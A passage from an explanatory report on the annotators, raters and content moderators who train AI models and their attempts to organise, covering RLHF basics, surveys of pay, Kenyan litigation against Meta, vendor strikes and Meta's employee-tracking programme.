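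Cities can also help drivers get their jobs back. Seattle's deactivation rules survived a legal challenge by Uber and Instacart. Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* reports that officials have helped more than 30 workers regain access to the apps since enforcement began in January 2025. This is a small number, but those workers didn't need a union or a lawyer to get back on.

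None of the gains in the table gives drivers a right to refuse the use of their data for training. The Amsterdam claim is the most direct attempt to win that right.

Annotators could probably use European privacy law more easily than a city's pay rule, because it covers a company's operations in the EU even when the worker lives elsewhere. An annotator in Nairobi whose vendor ran its platform from Amsterdam could ask why software had closed her account. She would learn how the vendor judged her work, but not which model the developer had trained with it.

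## Annotators: organising the people who train and rate models

In 2008, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were already warning each other about bad customers. They mostly labelled pictures and text for a few cents a task. Annotators now teach frontier models how to answer difficult questions, so a developer has more to lose if they stop work. They have still won very little, mainly because developers can move the work elsewhere.

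### How a rating changes a model

Annotators' judgments enter a model during post-training. The standard method has four steps:

1. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model gives several answers to each new prompt, and annotators choose the best.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers annotators will prefer.
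4. The main model produces many more answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the main model to get higher scores.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The difference between two scores predicts how often annotators will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1 point higher, annotators should choose it 73 per cent of the time, rising to 88 per cent if it scores 2 points higher.

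OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in a 2022 paper. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked the answers. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The work of a few dozen people thus improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times larger did, at least as judged by similar raters.

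Experts now often write marking criteria that a computer can apply. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria, and an AI model checks answers against them. The woman who worked briefly for Mercor also wrote criteria of this kind. A developer can keep using such criteria after the expert who wrote them has left.

### From cheap labels to paid experts

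Early image-recognition systems needed huge numbers of simple labels. Tens of thousands of Mechanical Turk workers checked the pictures in ImageNet, a collection researchers used to train and compare these systems. Later, chatbot developers needed people who could write well and judge difficult answers.

*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes how this changed hiring at GlobalLogic, a vendor owned by Hitachi. In 2023, GlobalLogic began recruiting "super raters" to work on Google's AI products. Most had a master's degree or a doctorate. They earned $20 an hour or more, while generalist raters started at $16.

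Google's engineers set the projects and GlobalLogic managed the raters, but staffing agencies employed some of the raters. These raters had two companies, their agency and GlobalLogic, between them and the model's developer. After the agencies took their share, they earned about two thirds as much as their colleagues.

Mercor's contractors received roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026, which shows how much developers now spend on more specialised work. But cheap data work still exists. The German article *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* ("Data workers behind AI join forces"; Dachwitz, 2026) mentions a woman in Chile who films her housework to train robots.

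### Pay and conditions in the United States and Kenya

In 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises Google's employees and contractors, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports the results.

| Survey finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Worry about meeting their financial responsibilities | 86% |
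| Rely on public assistance | 25% |
| Spend at least three hours a week waiting for tasks | 66% |
| Receive pay when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Regularly get tasks they aren't trained for | 87% |
| Have health insurance from their employer | 23% |
| Believe they are training AI to replace their own jobs | 36% |

The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Someone who also spent eight unpaid hours a week waiting for tasks would average $11.76 an hour.

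The survey is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are across the workforce. Even a random sample of 160 people would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer a union's questions.

Pay in Kenya is far lower. *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* (Arets) reports that Ephantus Kanyugi earned about $180 a month labelling data in an office for the vendor CloudFactory and spent about $80 of it on travel. He then joined Remotasks, an online platform owned by Scale AI, where he made $10 to $20 an hour at first. As more people joined, his pay fell to $2 for three hours' work. Customers could also refuse to pay for a whole batch because of one bad image.

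Some of the work is also harmful. Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia for *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Asia spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame. In a second job he wrote messages for AI companions, pretending to be various people. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress.

### Reviews and letters on Mechanical Turk

Customers on Mechanical Turk could reject a worker's answers but keep them without paying. In 2008 the researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a browser extension that let workers review customers and see each other's reviews while choosing tasks.

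In a later experiment, the economists Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov found that tasks from well-reviewed customers paid about 40 per cent more per hour, partly because those customers rejected less work. The reviews helped workers avoid the worst customers without any negotiation, but they didn't make Amazon change its rules.

Dynamo, launched in 2014, let workers propose campaigns anonymously and vote on them. One campaign produced guidelines for academic researchers on paying fairly and identifying themselves, and many researchers signed. In another, workers sent letters to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, asking him to see them as skilled people rather than cheap parts of a computer system. He isn't known to have replied, and Amazon continued to let customers reject work. The academics had professional reputations to protect, which probably made them easier to persuade.

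### The Nairobi moderators

Content moderators decide which posts a social network should remove. They often work for the same vendors as annotators, and companies can use their decisions to train software. Daniel Motaung moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, an American vendor. Sama dismissed him in 2019 after he tried to organise a union. He sued Sama and Meta in 2022, accusing them of exploitation and union-busting.

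Sama stopped moderating for Facebook in early 2023 and told about 260 moderators that it was cutting their jobs. According to Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports the moderators, Meta intended to move the work to another vendor, Majorel. More than 180 of the moderators sued. That May, over 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT voted to form the African Content Moderators Union.

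A Nairobi judge soon issued an interim ruling that blocked the dismissals and held Meta legally responsible for the workers, according to NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the “true employer” of 260 moderators*. The two sides then tried mediation, but the moderators rejected an offer as too low. In December 2023 another judge ruled that Meta was not in contempt of court for failing to pay them, according to DW's *Kenya* (2023).

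Meta also argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but lost on appeal in September 2024. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* put the moderators' claim at $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each. The labour court postponed its rulings in February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Two months later it ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify, as Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reported.

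A final ruling that Meta was the true employer would matter for more than compensation, because annotators' unions everywhere struggle to bargain with the company that sets the terms. Another Kenyan ruling could also help. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that it lets outsourced workers join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplaces. But Motaung lost his job seven years ago and still has no final judgment, which is a long time for a union to keep workers together.

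### The Data Labelers Association

Kanyugi and nine other data workers formed a group in late 2023. They found it difficult to register a trade union in Kenya, so in February 2025 they launched the Data Labelers Association instead. Its founders had trained thousands of annotators and still had their contact details, which helped them sign up 800 members within a few months. Most members hide their membership because they fear that platforms will retaliate.

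The association wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. It has also worked with government ministries on a code of conduct for employers. Kanyugi told Arets that CloudFactory was already willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses. That would be a real gain for people who spend almost half their pay on getting to work, but Kanyugi was describing the company's willingness, not a signed agreement.

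The association's founders got the idea from moderators in Essen, Germany, who had won screen breaks and special glasses to reduce eye strain. Kinyua, the association's president, recalls in *Organizing Across Borders* how practical those gains seemed. The Essen moderators had a works council, an elected body that German employers must consult, but the Kenyans had no equivalent. Turkopticon helped pay for the association's launch event, but Kinyua writes that the association underestimated how much money and staff it would need afterwards.

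### Google's raters

In 2023, the vendor Appen raised pay for American raters working on Google's AI from $10 to $14.50 an hour after they complained and organised with the Alphabet Workers Union. In 2024, Google ended its Appen contract, which had provided about 30 per cent of the vendor's revenue. Silva reports that Google said it was improving efficiency and moving the work to new suppliers. The pay rise may not have caused Google's decision, but it couldn't protect the raters from it.

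The union then concentrated on GlobalLogic. In January 2025 union members used the company's social channels to send all 1,800 colleagues a survey on pay and conditions. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. A manager encouraged raters to keep chatting about films and pets, but said money and days off weren't appropriate topics.

Ricardo Levario, a former teacher and one of the organisers, complained to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied on a Monday morning, and Levario had lost his job by one o'clock that day. Union membership tripled. The union filed a federal complaint accusing GlobalLogic of illegally restricting discussion of pay, as Fortune (2025) reported. In April the raters published a letter demanding fairer pay and job security.

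GlobalLogic later laid off more than 200 raters in at least two rounds, according to Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*, which summarises a Wired investigation. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* links these dismissals to the campaign. The link is more plausible for individual organisers than for the whole group, because the company had already laid off hundreds of people at the start of the year. The union isn't known to have won a contract for the raters.

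Google says that Hitachi employs the raters and is responsible for their conditions. American labour law can require two companies to bargain as joint employers, and the National Labor Relations Board ordered Google to bargain on this basis with YouTube staff who worked for the vendor Cognizant. But Google let its contract with Cognizant expire, and an appeal court cancelled the order because there was nothing left to bargain over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test* (2025).

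In April 2026 the board again ordered Google to bargain, this time alongside the vendor Accenture. Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) explains that the decision lets Google contest its status as a joint employer in court. The workers are writers and design analysts who won their first contract in December 2024, according to NABET-CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*. Their contract shows that contractors on a Google project can win a collective agreement, though raters have not yet won one.

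### The Covalen strike

Covalen, a vendor in Dublin, provides Meta with content moderation and AI training. It announced 420 job losses in November 2025 and later redeployed about 100 people, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026). Members of the Communications Workers' Union went on strike in January over redundancy pay and union recognition.

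Covalen offered only the legal minimum. CWU's *Workers at outsourcing firm Covalen to take strike action* (2026) describes this as two weeks' pay for each year of service plus one week, with weekly pay capped at €600. Someone with five years' service would get at most €6,600. Irish law doesn't require an employer to recognise a union, so Covalen could refuse to negotiate.

Covalen announced about 720 more possible redundancies in April. RTÉ's *CWU calls on Govt to intervene over Covalen job cuts* reported that most were in an AI project. The Journal reported that the union had more than 300 members at the company and that over 100 voted to continue the strikes. Members held one-day strikes in May and protested outside Meta's Dublin headquarters, but no settlement has been reported.

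The strikers had little power because Meta already planned to buy less of their work. A one-day strike could delay the remaining work but not increase Meta's demand for it. RTÉ's *Strike action at outsourcing firm Covalen begins* reports that Meta had announced in March that more advanced AI would reduce its reliance on outside moderators.

Something similar happened in Barcelona, where Telus, another Meta vendor, laid off 2,062 moderators in 2025, saying that its contract with Meta had ended. The main unions agreed to the redundancy terms. A smaller union later asked a court to cancel the dismissals, arguing that they were retaliation for legal action that more than half of the workers had started over alleged pay discrimination, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

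### Organising across borders

An international organisation could make it harder for developers to escape a dispute by moving the work. On 30 April 2025, moderators' unions from nine countries launched a global alliance with help from UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions. The alliance lets the unions compare conditions and make the same demands of several vendors. It hasn't negotiated a contract with a developer, and Fraizer noted that it had no American member at its launch.

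Data Workers United is newer and broader. More than a hundred people attended its online launch in late November 2026, according to Dachwitz. Over the next two years it plans to build a network, offer training, support workers in labour disputes and hold a world congress in autumn 2027. The Distributed AI Research Institute and the Berlin campaign group Superrr back it, and a charitable organisation linked to eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, funds it.

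This money solves the problem the Kenyan association ran into, but a donor-funded network isn't a union that can call a strike. To stop a developer moving work from Nairobi to Manila, the network would need annotators in Manila to turn the work down. They would give up income for strangers, perhaps without being allowed to say which project they were refusing. If Kenya and the Philippines both ratified Convention 193, annotators in both countries would at least have a better legal basis for organising.

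### Meta's own staff

Meta employees have had more success limiting the collection of training data. In April 2026 the company announced that it would record American employees' keystrokes, mouse clicks and screens to teach AI models how people use computers. The programme covered more than 200 applications and websites. Andrew Bosworth, the head of technology, told staff that they couldn't opt out on their work laptops, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*.

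Staff started a petition and left flyers in at least five offices. Their complaints included drained batteries, the recording of passwords and the fear that they were training their own replacements. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reported that one employee in London began a union drive with United Tech and Allied Workers.

In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for full exemptions, but the petition's organisers still wanted Meta to scrap the programme. Meta suspended it on 22 June after finding that employees across the company could see the sensitive data it had collected, according to Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*.

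The petition eventually gathered more than 1,800 signatures. Meta said participation would be optional if the programme returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Optional participation would give staff much stronger consent than a 30-minute pause. But the leak seems to have caused the suspension, so the petition deserves full credit only for the pause. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any models on the data already collected.

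Meta's staff were in a better bargaining position than annotators because Meta employed them directly and needed them for other work. Meta couldn't easily replace 1,800 employees just to keep recording screens.

| Campaign | Main result | Kind of concession |
|---|---|---|
| Turkopticon | Workers could find better-paying customers | None from Amazon |
| Dynamo | Academics signed guidelines on fair pay and identifying themselves | Payment and notice, both voluntary |
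| Nairobi moderators | Right to sue Meta in Kenya; claims undecided | None yet |
| Data Labelers Association | CloudFactory open to better terms | Payment, if carried out |
| Appen raters | Rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour | Payment |
| GlobalLogic raters | Dismissals and a legal complaint | None |
| Covalen workers | Strikes over redundancy and recognition | None reported |
| Meta staff | Pauses in recording; a promise of voluntary participation | Consent |

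### What annotators could hold over a developer

Annotators' work costs developers little, but annotators could gain bargaining power by withholding it when this would delay a model's release. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to raise that revenue by a tenth. Each week of delay would cost it about $38 million, while a thousand experts working 40 hours a week at $100 an hour cost $4 million a week. If the experts could stop the release, a settlement giving them half of the loss the developer would avoid would be worth almost five times their wages.

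Expert annotators could check a frontier AI developer through collective bargaining only if the developer had no other experts to turn to. Specialists in a narrow field might be scarce enough, particularly if the project needs people who also know the data vendor's methods. But a developer can recruit around the world, and a delay in one subject needn't stop it from releasing the rest of the model. Existing professional bodies, such as medical associations, may have a better chance of organising enough experts than a union that starts with one vendor's contractors.

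Annotators can also argue that bad working conditions produce bad models. Suppose careful annotators prefer answer A 88 per cent of the time, which is a gap of 2 points in the earlier formula. If 30 per cent of annotators are too rushed to read the answers and choose at random, A's share falls to 77 per cent, and the reward model learns a gap of only about 1.2 points.

When annotators make random mistakes, the reward model still learns which answer is better, and the developer can buy more ratings to compensate. Mistakes that many annotators share are worse because extra ratings only repeat them. For example, annotators who must judge medical answers without training may reward confidence over accuracy. Shared mistakes give developers a reason to pay for more time and training, but not to accept limits on what they build.

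Annotators can do more damage by disclosing what they know about a product's faults. In February 2026, annotators at Sama told Swedish journalists that they had seen people undressing and having sex in footage from Meta's smart glasses. British and Kenyan regulators opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta ended its contract with Sama, which then issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*.

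Talking to journalists brought a quick response from regulators, but it is a poor bargaining tactic. Once annotators have published what they know, they can't offer to keep it private in return for better terms. Threatening to publish it unless the company pays could also be a crime. Annotators who speak out also risk breaching confidentiality agreements, which make it hard even to find out who else works on the same model.

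Vendors are in a weak position too. Silva found that Google and Microsoft each appeared to use 15 vendors for data work, and that a single client could provide up to 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue. If 15 vendors shared Google's work equally and workers at one went on strike, the other 14 could make up the lost work by each doing about 7 per cent more, and the vendor with the strike might lose its main customer.

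A platform can also leave a country, as Remotasks did when it closed to Kenyan workers in March 2024. Leaving is cheap because the workers are contractors, so the platform owes them little or no redundancy pay.

### How far AI feedback can replace raters

Developers don't need a person to make every judgment. In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which people write a list of principles and a model uses them to judge which of two answers is less harmful. People still rated helpfulness. In 2023 Google researchers trained models on AI feedback alone. Raters preferred their summaries to the starting model's 71 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a model trained on human feedback. The researchers estimated that AI ratings cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

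Raters may also be helping to automate their own jobs. Wired found internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using human ratings to build an automated rater. At Covalen, most of the threatened jobs were in AI work, although Meta's announcement was about replacing moderators. These cases are good evidence that companies want to automate the work, but they don't show how many human ratings frontier developers still use.

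Other evidence from 2026 suggests that developers still need people to train and rate models. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclose human work on recent models, and the money going to Mercor's contractors shows that developers value it. Automation therefore seems to threaten general raters much more than specialists.

Even specialists may soon become easier to replace, because the criteria they write let an AI model do more of the grading. Their best chance to bargain is before they hand over those criteria. Instead of accepting a one-time payment for her hours, a specialist could ask for a fee each time the developer trains a new model with her criteria, similar to the term in Stim's music licence.

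### Has a campaign changed what a developer trained or released?

No annotators' union is known to have stopped a frontier developer from training or releasing a model. Meta's suspended recording programme is the nearest recent case, but it involved the company's own employees and a data leak.

Sama, a vendor, once refused work for OpenAI. In early 2022 it was labelling violent and sexual text for a safety filter, and began collecting images for a separate project. Time reported in 2023 that some of the images were illegal under American law, and that Sama then ended all its work for OpenAI eight months early. OpenAI said it had never asked for illegal images and blamed a misunderstanding.

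Sama's withdrawal stopped its workers from handling that material, but it didn't stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT later that year. Sama's managers made the decision, and some workers lost their jobs or moved to lower-paid projects. In 2023 Sama's chief executive also said the company would not take AI work that supported weapons of mass destruction or police surveillance. That policy limits how Sama's work can be used, but a developer can give the same work to a vendor without one.

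Annotators have also refused demands individually. Rachael Sawyer, who worked at GlobalLogic training Google's AI to filter violent and abusive content, declined to sign a waiver acknowledging that the work could harm her mental health. Fraizer reports that the company seems to have dropped the matter. Sawyer's refusal preserved her legal position, but it didn't change her conditions or give her any control over the project.

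The strongest counterexample comes from Google's staff. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. These decisions limited how Google's AI could be used, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and Google dropped the ban on weapons from its principles in 2025.

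The Intercept reported in 2019 that workers on a crowdsourcing platform had labelled images for Maven without knowing what the project was for, so they couldn't have joined the protest even if they had agreed with it. A union that wanted its members to be able to refuse military work would first have to win them the right to know who the customer is and what the data will train.

Google's staff are trying to regain some influence over military uses of its AI. Employees at Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionise in May 2026, partly to oppose such uses, according to Bansal. These employees have rarer skills than annotators and know more about what they are building, so an alliance with the developer's employees is more promising for annotators than a strike at one vendor.

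Many annotators care about how companies use AI. In the American survey, 54 per cent were concerned about surveillance. But even if all of them had refused to work on a surveillance tool, the other 46 per cent would still have been available. Many of the 54 per cent would also have found it hard to turn the work down, since 86 per cent of those surveyed were worried about money.
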